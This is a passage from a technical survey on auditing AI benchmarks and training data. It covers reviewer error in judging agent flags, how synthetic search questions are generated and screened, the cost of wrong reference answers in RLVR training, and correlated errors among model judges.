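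Buchanan and colleagues also tried the method on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. The Harbor-Index team reviewed every task, flagged or not, and confirmed 12 of the 14 flags (86%). The two precision figures use different standards, since a flag can be correct without leading to a repair. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that comparing flags with earlier fixes alone understates their auditor's precision. The auditor flagged 11 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that an earlier set of fixes hadn't touched, and a hand review found valid issues among them.

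### What reviewers' mistakes do to precision

Suppose an agent raises 100 flags, of which 90 are valid. Its reviewers wrongly reject one valid flag in five and wrongly accept one invalid flag in five:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid flags | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Invalid flags | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The agent's true precision is 90%, but reviewer errors make it appear to be 74%. These error rates are realistic. In the first round of DeepFact, experts rejected 8 of 40 correct challenges from its agent (20%) and accepted 4 of 23 incorrect ones (17%).

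In this example, the rejected flags are worth rechecking because 18 of the 26 are valid. Rechecking the 74 accepted flags would correct far fewer mistakes, since only 2 are wrong.

In general, if t is the true precision, x the share of valid flags that reviewers reject and w the share of invalid flags that they accept, the measured precision is

m = t(1 − x) + (1 − t)w

Solving for the true precision gives

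t = (m − w) / (1 − x − w)

With m = 0.74 and both error rates at 0.2, t is 0.54/0.6, or 90%.

Reviewer error can also make an agent look better than it is. If reviewers accept half of the invalid flags and reject only 5% of the valid ones, an agent with a true precision of 60% appears to have 77%, which is higher than the apparent precision of the 90% agent in the first example.

Reviewers strictly confirmed 73% of the major flags that Wang and colleagues sampled from their static audit. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of incorrect flags and wrongly rejected 20% of correct ones, the true precision would be about 88%. If they were more inclined to accept flags, it would be about 51%. Nobody has measured these reviewers' error rates, so the uncertainty is larger than the sampling error alone.

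### Ways to settle a dispute

The obvious remedy is a second expert who can't see the first one's decision. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two people reviewed 100 pairs of papers in which a language model had found a dispute over prior art (earlier work that may already contain a paper's idea). They agreed on whether the dispute was genuine for only 81 pairs. A third reviewer, who couldn't see their labels, judged the other 19, and the majority found 59 of the 100 disputes genuine.

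The rule for combining reviewers' decisions affects the result. The following table uses the same 100 flags and assumes that each reviewer makes mistakes 20% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule for confirming a flag | Valid flags confirmed | Invalid flags confirmed | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| Both of two accept | 57.6 | 0.4 | 58% |
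| Either of two accepts | 86.4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| At least two of three accept | 80.6 | 1.0 | 82% |

Counting a flag as correct when either reviewer accepts it gives the true figure here only because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Real reviewers also influence each other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators often deferred to the first when the topic was slightly outside their own field, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

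Another option is to have someone compare the evidence on both sides. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark about claims in peer reviews, hid from a human arbiter which of two models had produced each label and shuffled the order of the labels. The arbiter sided with one model in about 49% of disputes and the other in about 41%, and rejected both in about 10%. In a dispute over a reference answer, the recorded answer and the agent's correction can likewise both be wrong. The question should then count as faulty, but an arbiter who can only choose between the two answers can't record that.

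The question's author can also help, as in the organisers' review of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The author knows the intended meaning, which a solver has to infer from the wording. But authors have a reason to defend their answers, so including them in the review will probably lower the measured share of faulty questions.

If the evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, the auditor can mark the item as disputed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) keeps one corrected label per item for scoring but publishes every reviewer's choice and reasons. With disputed items, the error rate becomes a range instead of a single number. In the Claude Opus 4.5 audit of Terminal-Bench 2, precision was 67% if the three undecided flags were wrong, 87% if they were right, and 83% if they were left out.

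### Do reviewers defer to the agent?

The main argument against letting agents initiate revisions is that a persuasive case may convince the reviewer even when it is wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* with 162 members of the public, who checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, one saw three retrieved passages, and one saw an explanation from a language model that had been prompted to justify the answer.

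The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the published averages:

| What the group saw | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Retrieved passages | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | about 60% |

If these answers had been an agent's flags, the agent's true precision would have been 70%, but reviewers who read its explanations would have measured it at 86.5%. Those reviewers were also the fastest group, which makes this kind of review tempting.

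*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% with no help and 54% with retrieved passages. Showing arguments for both sides reduced the effect, but people still did no better than with the passages alone.

Expertise reduces deference to AI suggestions but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

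When reviewers defer to a model's suggestions, the model also scores higher against the resulting answer key. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label quotations by theme. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The labels were subjective, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the assisted labels were worse, but they were no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

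The evidence is mixed. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who used an AI system to check facts. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the underlying evidence to spot misleading explanations. DeepFact's experts also resisted most of the agent's incorrect challenges. They had recorded their own verdicts first and knew that both the agent's labels and their own contained errors.

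Reviewers can judge a flagged question from the question, the reference answer and the sources before they see the agent's argument. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels text with the help of language models, similarly reveals a model's output only after the annotator has made an initial judgement. Reviewers may miss a subtle fault at first, but they can still change their verdict after reading the argument. Recording both verdicts shows how often the argument changed a reviewer's mind, and including some flags already known to be false shows how often it did so wrongly.

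## How are training questions screened, and what does a wrong answer cost?

Training a search agent takes thousands of hard questions, too many for experts to write and check one at a time. So developers have language models generate the questions and other models screen them, and people read only a sample. If a faulty question gets through, training can reward the wrong behaviour.

### How the questions are made

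Question generators usually start from the answer. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks an entity from Wikipedia and builds a graph of facts around it from linked web pages and the public database Wikidata. An agent adds connections until the graph contains loops, so that a solver has to reconcile several facts at once. A model then writes a question from part of the graph. One graph can supply dozens of questions, which keeps the cost down.

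A question written this way is often too easy because it contains names and dates that a solver can search for, so the next step is to obscure them. In *SearchArt*, the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026) tells its generator to disguise names, places, dates and numbers. *REDSearcher* replaces some of them with descriptions that the solver needs a tool to work out, such as a city about two hours' drive west of another place, or a scholar with roughly a given number of citations. These descriptions often fit more than the intended answer. Several towns may be two hours away, and the scholar's citation count will keep rising.

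*Bathys* chooses three or four clues so that any two of them still allow at least two answers and only the full set allows one, so loosening a single clue can make a question ambiguous. One of its questions asks for the release year of a film with Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. If the generator loosened the clue about Oldman to "an actor who has won an Academy Award", *Inception* (2010) would fit as well as *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012), because it has Hardy, Caine and the Oscar winner Marion Cotillard. A model that answered 2010 during training would get no reward, just as if it had made the year up.

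### Five yes-or-no questions

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, avoid part of this problem by building chains. They start with an existing question about a picture and add links, each of which asks about the previous answer. A picture might show a bridge, for example, the next link might ask who designed it, and the one after that where the designer studied. GPT-5.1 writes each link from a web page. GPT-5 then searches the web and checks five things:

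- Does the source support the answer?
- Does the question name the previous answer?
- Does the question have only one answer?
- Will the answer stay the same over time?
- Would the question stop having a unique answer without the name?

If GPT-5 answers no to any of the checks, the system discards the link and tries another passage, so wrongly rejecting a sound link does little harm. The fourth check excludes many sound questions, such as who manages a football club, but their answers would go out of date anyway.

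A chain has exactly one answer if every link does, so the verifier can check one link at a time. This doesn't work for questions like the one about the film, where the answer depends on how several clues overlap. In a chain, one wrong link can make every later answer wrong. Three annotators reviewed each of 444 chains and found 89.4% of the links' answers correct. If errors were independent, every answer would be right in 80% of two-link chains but only 64% of four-link chains. Errors probably cluster, so the share of fully correct chains may be higher.

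The annotators also found 97.7% of the finished questions understandable, but a clear question can still have a wrong answer or several right ones. MTA-Agent doesn't search separately for other correct answers, so it relies on GPT-5 to detect them while checking the other four points.

The finished dataset has 21,155 questions, of which 8,456 are the original picture questions and 12,699 are new. Peng and colleagues put the average cost at $0.28 per question.

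### Keeping the questions an agent can solve

*REDSearcher* and *SearchArt* screen questions mainly by having agents try to answer them without seeing the reference answer. If an agent reaches the same answer by searching, the question is probably solvable and the reference answer is probably right.

*REDSearcher* runs five checks, from cheap to expensive:

1. A model tries the question without tools. If it succeeds, the question is too easy and is out.
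2. A program enters the question into a search engine and drops it if the answer doesn't appear in the snippets of the top 50 results.
3. A model compares the question with the facts used to write it and removes contradictions.
4. A strong agent makes several attempts with tools. The question stays if at least one attempt reaches the reference answer.
5. The question goes if the agent's attempts also turned up a plausible alternative answer.

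The second check probably discards some good questions. A well-disguised question shares few words with the page that answers it, so the first search may not turn up the answer even if it is easy to find after three.

*SearchArt* also begins by removing questions that a model can answer from memory. The same model then tries each remaining question N times with search. If no attempt matches the reference answer, the question may be invalid or too hard for that model, so the Huawei team passes it to a stronger agent. The team discards the question only if the stronger agent also fails every time.

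The chance that at least one attempt matches the reference answer depends heavily on the number of attempts. The table gives this chance, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance of a match on each attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

A sound question that the agent solves one time in ten has a 34% chance of being kept after four attempts and an 81% chance after 16. The same odds apply to a question with a wrong reference answer if the agent makes the generator's mistake one time in ten, perhaps because both read the same misleading page. Allowing more attempts therefore keeps more hard questions but also more wrong answers.

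A single match with the reference answer is also weak evidence that the answer is unique. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and each attempt has a 30% chance of finding the recorded one and a 30% chance of finding the other. With four attempts, the question passes the fourth check 76% of the time. If *REDSearcher*'s fifth check caught every rival answer the attempts produced, the question would pass both checks only 21% of the time. Chu and colleagues call this check a heuristic and don't claim that it guarantees uniqueness. It can also discard a sound question when the agent finds a plausible but wrong answer.

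*SearchArt* discards questions whose answers are inconsistent across repeated attempts, but it describes this check only for questions modelled on real users' requests. Among its other questions, it gives priority to difficult ones, which the first agent gets right in no more than half of its attempts. This preference may favour questions with more than one correct answer. A question that the agent solves 80% of the time has an 18% chance of counting as difficult over four attempts. If the question had a second correct answer and the agent split its successes evenly between the two, it would match the reference only 40% of the time, and the chance would rise to 82%.

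Any screen of this kind also loses the questions its agent can never solve, even though they might be the most useful for training a better agent. *Glasseek*, whose generation method *Bathys* adopted, instead labels a question hard when its final solver fails and sends it for another review of uniqueness and solvability. But a strong model must already have solved the question from scratch in an earlier check, so *Glasseek* still loses questions that model can't solve.

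University-level annotators reviewed 500 of *REDSearcher*'s questions for logical consistency and sufficient evidence, and over 85% passed. Up to 15% may therefore be faulty, and these two checks would not necessarily reveal a second correct answer. People given 30 minutes to search solved 47% of the questions, and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 40%. Most of the unsolved questions are probably hard rather than faulty, since far more questions passed review than were solved.

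Chu and colleagues apparently didn't consider this clean enough for reinforcement learning. They report that generated questions often have several valid answers or an inconsistent reference answer. They added a verifier agent that looks up evidence and compares it with the question's records and an earlier attempt. In their human evaluation, the agent cut the error rate to 10% of what it had been, so if 15% of questions were faulty before, 1.5% would be afterwards. That is a large improvement, but its value also depends on how many sound questions the agent removed.

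### Looking for rivals during screening

*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for other valid answers part of writing the question. It says that disguising entities, the most common way to make questions harder, "often yields non-unique or incorrect answers". In one of its two pipelines, a generator starts with two or three disguised conditions, and an attacker searches for a different answer that also meets them all. If it finds one, an analyzer adds a condition that rules it out, and the attacker tries again.

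In the invented question about the River Arle, the generator asks for a bridge that carries a railway and opened in the 1930s. The intended answer is Holm Bridge. The attacker finds that Weir Bridge also fits, so the analyzer adds that the bridge has three arches, which is true only of Holm Bridge. The loop ends when the attacker finds no other answer and the question has enough conditions, or after ten rounds.

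Zhu and colleagues argue that the process converges because each new condition removes some of the remaining rival answers. Adding a condition can't create a rival, but the loop stops when the attacker can't find any more, and some may remain. After the loop ends, a model rewrites the conditions in ordinary language and obscures key names to prevent leaks. If the new wording is broader than the condition the attacker tested, a rival that had been ruled out can fit again.

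This design loses fewer sound questions than one that discards every suspect question. If the attacker reports a false rival answer, an unnecessary condition is added, which may make the question easier, but the question stays in the set. The attacker doesn't have to find the intended answer, so a question can't fail this step for being too hard, but passing is no evidence that anyone could solve it.

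Zhu and colleagues manually reviewed 100 questions from the combined dataset and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10. If the count was nine, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. "Clear mismatch" also seems to mean that the recorded answer was wrong, and a reviewer could easily miss another correct answer that nobody had recorded.

*Bathys* checks the finished wording of a question. Its uniqueness agent tries to answer the question and searches for competing answers before it sees the reference answer and the evidence. This order should make the agent less likely to interpret every vague phrase to fit the reference answer. For example, someone who knows that the answer is Rishi Kapoor may never wonder whether "school" could mean an acting studio. Once the agent has seen the reference answer, it can also audit the evidence.

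A second agent, which sees only the question, measures how often it can be solved. *Bathys* also tests the question with only two of its clues at a time, to find alternative answers and shortcuts. It then uses the records of the attempts to solve the question, and any alternative answers, to guide repairs, such as restoring a detail that the disguise had removed. *Bathys* puts the repaired question through all the checks again and discards it if it still fails after a fixed number of repairs.

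Candidate questions that the agent can't resolve don't pass. As in the CMASS audit, this rule discards some sound questions, but generating another question costs much less than settling a doubtful one. The rule also pushes the dataset towards well-documented subjects, so an agent trained on it gets less practice with obscure ones.

### What a wrong answer does in training

How strict the screening should be depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Most of the experiments on this use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and each response i gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

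A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 responses and 12 are correct, but the reference answer is wrong and matches two of the other four. Those two get an advantage of about +2.6, and the other 14, including all 12 correct ones, get about −0.4. Training on this question therefore makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer that it had rarely given.

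If none of the 16 responses matches the wrong reference answer, all the rewards are zero, and so are the advantages. The model then learns nothing from the question, and the computing time is wasted. A wrong reference answer therefore probably does the most harm when it is a mistake the model already tends to make.

### The claim that wrong answers do little harm

Several experiments in 2025 suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect answers, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by up to 24 points. The model finished within about five points of the same model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

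Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data behind the first result. Both had also worked on SAR-Agent, the agent that audited the BIRD text-to-SQL benchmark. They read 20 random answers labelled incorrect in Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that eight were correct, which means that the model said to have learned from wrong answers had learned partly from right ones. Some problems had several right answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers failed to match the same answer written in a different form.

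They then removed the correct answers in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original reference answer and listed every correct answer.
2. A program, Math-Verify, compared the supposedly incorrect answer with the list.
3. GPT-5 looked again at the answers that the program had not matched, to catch equivalent forms such as 4√2 and 5.656854.
4. People read 100 random cases. When they found mistakes by GPT-5, they added the pattern to its instructions, ran it again and drew a new sample.

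The pipeline removed 16.4% of the answers, leaving 12,769 problems paired with wrong answers. Most of its errors are harmless. If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer as correct, the pipeline may discard a wrong answer it should have kept, which only makes the dataset smaller.

The judge made no mistakes in the final sample of 100. When n items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so Zhu and Kang put the judge's error rate below 3%. Up to about 380 of the 12,769 answers could therefore still be correct. Any correct answers left in the set would make training on it look less harmful than it is, so they can't explain the damage that Zhu and Kang later found.

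The 40% in the first sample is much higher than the 16.4% that the pipeline removed. If 16.4% were the true share, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have had unusually many correct answers by chance, or the pipeline may have missed some, although the clean final sample is evidence against that. Zhu and Kang describe 16% as a minimum.

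### The cost in mathematics

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the re-verified wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME, an American competition, and 8.5 lower on the easier AMC. A model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, did about as well as the one trained on wrong answers, or better. Much of the improvement in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from learning the expected format.

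The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. It also reasoned less, averaging 932 tokens (words or parts of words) per response on AIME, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct answers. When each model had several attempts at a problem, the one trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

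Random answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is surprising, because a random number should seldom match any response, so the model should seldom learn anything from it. Perhaps the few accidental matches were enough to harm the model, because each was rewarded heavily when the rest of its group got nothing.

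Few real datasets have only wrong answers, so the results for partly wrong data are more useful. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. If the same relationship held for search questions, an agent trained on a dataset like *REDSearcher*'s, with up to 15% faulty questions, would lose perhaps two points. The comparison is loose because many of those questions may instead have a second correct answer or unsupported clues, which distort rewards in other ways.

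Changing the training method didn't make up for the wrong answers. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to basic GRPO with half the answers wrong, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on correct answers. One was designed to correct for wrong rewards and was given the true error rate. An overall error rate doesn't identify which questions are wrong, but a verifier agent that flags individual questions does.

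### The cost of real annotation errors

The mathematics experiment used deliberately wrong answers. To test errors that people had made, Zhu and Kang took 600 random questions from BIRD's training set. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 of the questions (62%).

They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected questions. They tested the models on a version of BIRD Mini-Dev that Arcwise had corrected, so that benchmark errors would not hide the difference. Every model scored lower after training on the original questions than after training on the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

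With 62% of the questions faulty, real errors hurt performance here about as much as entirely wrong answers did in mathematics. Human errors may do more harm because they follow patterns. If annotators repeatedly misread the same column, a model can learn the misreading and apply it to new questions. This is only a possible explanation, though, because the tasks, models and training methods all differ.

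Some of the gain may also come from consistency. Both sets of corrections follow careful reviewers' judgement about how to read vague questions, so a model trained on one set could learn conventions that help it on the other. This would still be a benefit of cleaning the data, but it would not come only from having fewer wrong answers.

### Does RLVR tolerate noise after all?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) got a much more reassuring result with programming problems. During training, they sometimes swapped passes and failures in every test result for a whole group of responses. Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of its normal score when up to 20% of groups were swapped, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

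Reversing a whole group's results turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average training signal is 60% as strong as it should be, but still in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues also chose again which groups to reverse each time a question came up, so errors on the same question tended to cancel out. They say their experiments don't cover persistent errors, such as a reference answer that is wrong every time the question appears. Zhu and Kang make a similar objection to Lv and colleagues' reversed rewards, because commonly used checkers give the same verdict each time.

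*Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as the share of correct responses that get a reward minus the share of incorrect responses that do. According to the paper, noise mostly slows learning when J is above zero, but when J is below zero, more training can make the model worse. Reversing 20% of rewards gives a J of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on every question.

Suppose 20% of a dataset's questions have wrong reference answers like the one in the example with 16 responses. On those questions, no correct responses are rewarded and half of the incorrect ones are, so J is −0.5. On the other 80%, J is 1. The average J is 0.7, which looks better than 0.6, but the model is steadily learning the wrong thing on a fifth of the questions. An average error rate doesn't show this. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute in the same way, by separating random errors from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes.

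*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation less well. It replaced reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is close to what Zhu and Kang did. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Once half the answers were wrong, Qwen models got worse on graph problems and Llama got worse on mathematics and science. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because a model can keep a gain over its untrained version and still do worse than one trained on clean data. Some of the replacement answers could also have been correct, as in Shao and colleagues' dataset.

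The effect of wrong answers also depends on the model and benchmark. Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, but Llama models gained little or got worse. The test questions may have been in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's responses are. In either case, a developer who saw the score rise could wrongly conclude that the reference answers were good enough.

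These experiments used mathematics, science, graph, programming and database questions, and the results may differ for search questions. Faulty search questions more often have a second correct answer, and an agent may take dozens of steps before it gets one reward. Training one copy of an agent on an unscreened search dataset and another on the screened version, with the same number of questions, would directly measure how much faulty questions harm training.

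## Where does automated auditing go wrong?

Some audits fail because the agent never sees evidence that exists. Zhao and colleagues describe a case from live web search, where a question asks which of the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per million people in 2023 ranked as most equal in that year's Gender Equality Index. The answer is Finland. An OECD web page has the 2023 machine figures but shows the 2022 ones by default. Readers can change the year with a control on the page, but the web address stays the same, so a verifier that only reads the page as it first loads can't see the 2023 figures. FineVerify's verifier returned "not found" for a condition that was true.

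Cases like this may explain part of FineVerify's weaker results on the live web. With GPT-5-mini, the method picked a right answer, when one was available, 99.2% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed set of documents, but only 89.0% of the time on DeepSearchQA, where it searched the web. The two benchmarks also have different questions, which may also have contributed to the drop. A browsing tool that can operate a page's controls would help, as would a record of the pages the agent tried, so that a person could spot the problem quickly.

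A fixed collection stops pages from changing, but an agent can still miss what is in it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, searching ClimbMix, failed 34 of the 423 CMASS questions. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the supporting documents directly, it answered 32 of the 34. They point out that this doesn't show whether the model had missed the evidence or had found and misread it.

A model can also answer correctly after an incomplete search. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS, the same model answered 85.0% correctly, but its searches returned support for only 75.5% of the reasoning steps. An auditor needs evidence for every condition in a question, so the CMASS revision agent searches again before it changes one, even if an earlier agent has already looked for the missing fact.

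### Pages that mislead

An agent can go wrong by relying on one page when other pages disagree with it. One DeepSearchQA question asks for six exoplanets and their distances in increasing order, and the reference answer puts one of them, MWC 758 c, at 520 light-years. Documents in ClimbMix give about 460, 500 or 650. An agent that read only one of these documents would report a contradiction, although nothing shows that its source is better than the question writer's. The CMASS revision drops the distances and keeps the order of the planets, which is the same whichever value is right.

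Old pages can make an outdated answer look correct. Margaret Atwood was shortlisted for the Booker Prize again in 2019, so a genuine quotation from a 2018 page would support HotpotQA's outdated count of her shortlistings. Stating a date in the question avoids this, as long as the agent also checks that its evidence covers that date.

A third CMASS case shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on the question's source. A Total Recall QA question asks, in effect, how many siblings Louisa May Alcott had besides Anna. The reference answer is two because the source data listed only sisters, but other documents mention a brother who lived for two days. The revised question asks about sisters instead.

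Names can make two people look like one, or one person look like several. The writer of the question about *The Little Mermaid* mistook two people with the same name for one person. The opposite problem arose with a BrowseComp-Plus question that asks for the first name of a geologist who explored a site with dinosaur footprints. Sources call him Sadiq Malkani, M. Sadiq Malkani and Muhammad Sadiq Malkani, and FineVerify's verifier found full support for "Sadiq", "M." and "Muhammad". A program that only counted supported answers would report three competing answers, even though they all refer to the same man. Whether two names belong to one person is best treated as a separate condition that needs its own evidence.

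### When the web repeats the answer key

People often copy benchmark questions and their answers onto the web. If a reference answer is wrong, the copy is wrong too, but an agent can mistake it for independent confirmation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents meet such copies while answering medical questions. The agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams.

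The agents also tended to adopt the leaked answers they found. On MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research had the right provisional answer 19% of the time just before it read a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, which counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong. In one published example, though, the agent clearly abandoned its own reasoning after it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site.

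These agents were answering questions, not auditing them, and the experiment didn't test wrong answer keys. But an auditor that deferred to a leaked key in the same way could mark a wrong answer "supported" and cite the key as evidence. A script that checks quotations wouldn't catch the error, because the quotation would be real.

Blocking the sites that host datasets prevents only some leaks, because copies also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues look for long stretches of text that a page shares with the question, then ask a model whether the page also gives away the answer. On one human-labelled benchmark, the model's check caught 83.3% of the leaks with no false alarms. CMASS excludes a question if a single document reproduces both the question and the answer, but an auditor could keep the question and disregard the page.

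### Incomplete checks

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that, even with the right documents, their agents sometimes left out conditions, accepted partial matches or overlooked other answers. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the questions show how such mistakes can occur.

When a question asks for a fact "according to" a named source, an agent can easily confirm the fact without checking that the source reported it. The CMASS auditor links every part of the question's wording to a piece of evidence, which makes this omission visible.

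Errors are harder to spot when a clue partly matches the answer. One BrowseComp-Plus question includes a clue about a former "head of state" who shares a first name with a Disney character. The clue refers to Moana Carcasses, who was prime minister of Vanuatu and therefore head of government, not head of state. An agent that checked only whether he led the country would accept the clue. The audit corrected the title in the clue and left the answer unchanged.

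An agent can also stop too soon and miss a second correct answer. Another BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the title of a book about an addictive substance made from a flower. Its author must have sold a collection of works between 2000 and 2020, and two people with the same surname must have paid for it. The reference answer, Barbara Hodgson's *In the Arms of Morpheus*, meets every condition, but so does her *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon*. Zhao and colleagues found the second book because they had switched off FineVerify's early stop for the audit.

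An agent may be more likely to make all these mistakes if it sees the reference answer first. The best measurements of this effect are of human annotators. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed label for an object in a picture with annotators who didn't. On some datasets, those who saw a proposed label were more likely to choose it, but on KITTI, another image dataset, the effect was weak or absent. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects are, so it may be stronger for vaguely worded questions.

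Hiding the reference answer at first, as *Bathys* does, is an easy precaution. The agent still needs a second pass with the answer visible, because it will fail to answer many hard questions without it, and those failures are weak evidence of whether the questions are sound.

Verdicts also vary between runs. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report that rerunning their agents on the same documents could change both the evidence and the decision to accept a question, but they don't say how often. In a related task, two models independently judged whether 23,096 documents supported parts of a question and disagreed in 8.8% of cases. Running an audit twice and having a person review the differences would catch some unstable verdicts, but not mistakes that recur in every run, such as those caused by the faulty instruction in the RealCompanion audit or by GPT-5.4's tendency to assume its own code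 is wrong.

### Mistakes that models share

An auditor that makes the same mistake as the models under test may endorse a wrong reference answer that they also give, or flag a right one that they all miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

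Those figures count every departure from the reference answer as an error, so some of the agreement must come from questions where both models were right and the answer key was wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 missed 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and six of those questions were faulty. But the paper describes these cases as exceptional and says the reference answer is usually right. Near-unanimous agreement on one alternative is a good reason to check a question, and a much stronger one than failure by every model.

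More recent models from different developers still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth roughly

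n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

Wrong labels could also inflate this correlation. Hossain and colleagues found little effect when they randomly changed up to 10% of the labels, but they report this check for a panel of five weaker models, each run with two kinds of prompt, whose verdicts were wrong over a third of the time. For models that appear to be wrong only 8% of the time, mislabelling 2% of the items could account for a quarter of the apparent errors, and all three models would share those errors.

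*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using labels from 100 people per item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagree about many of these items, so this error rate may be lower for questions with clearer answers.

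Choosing models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

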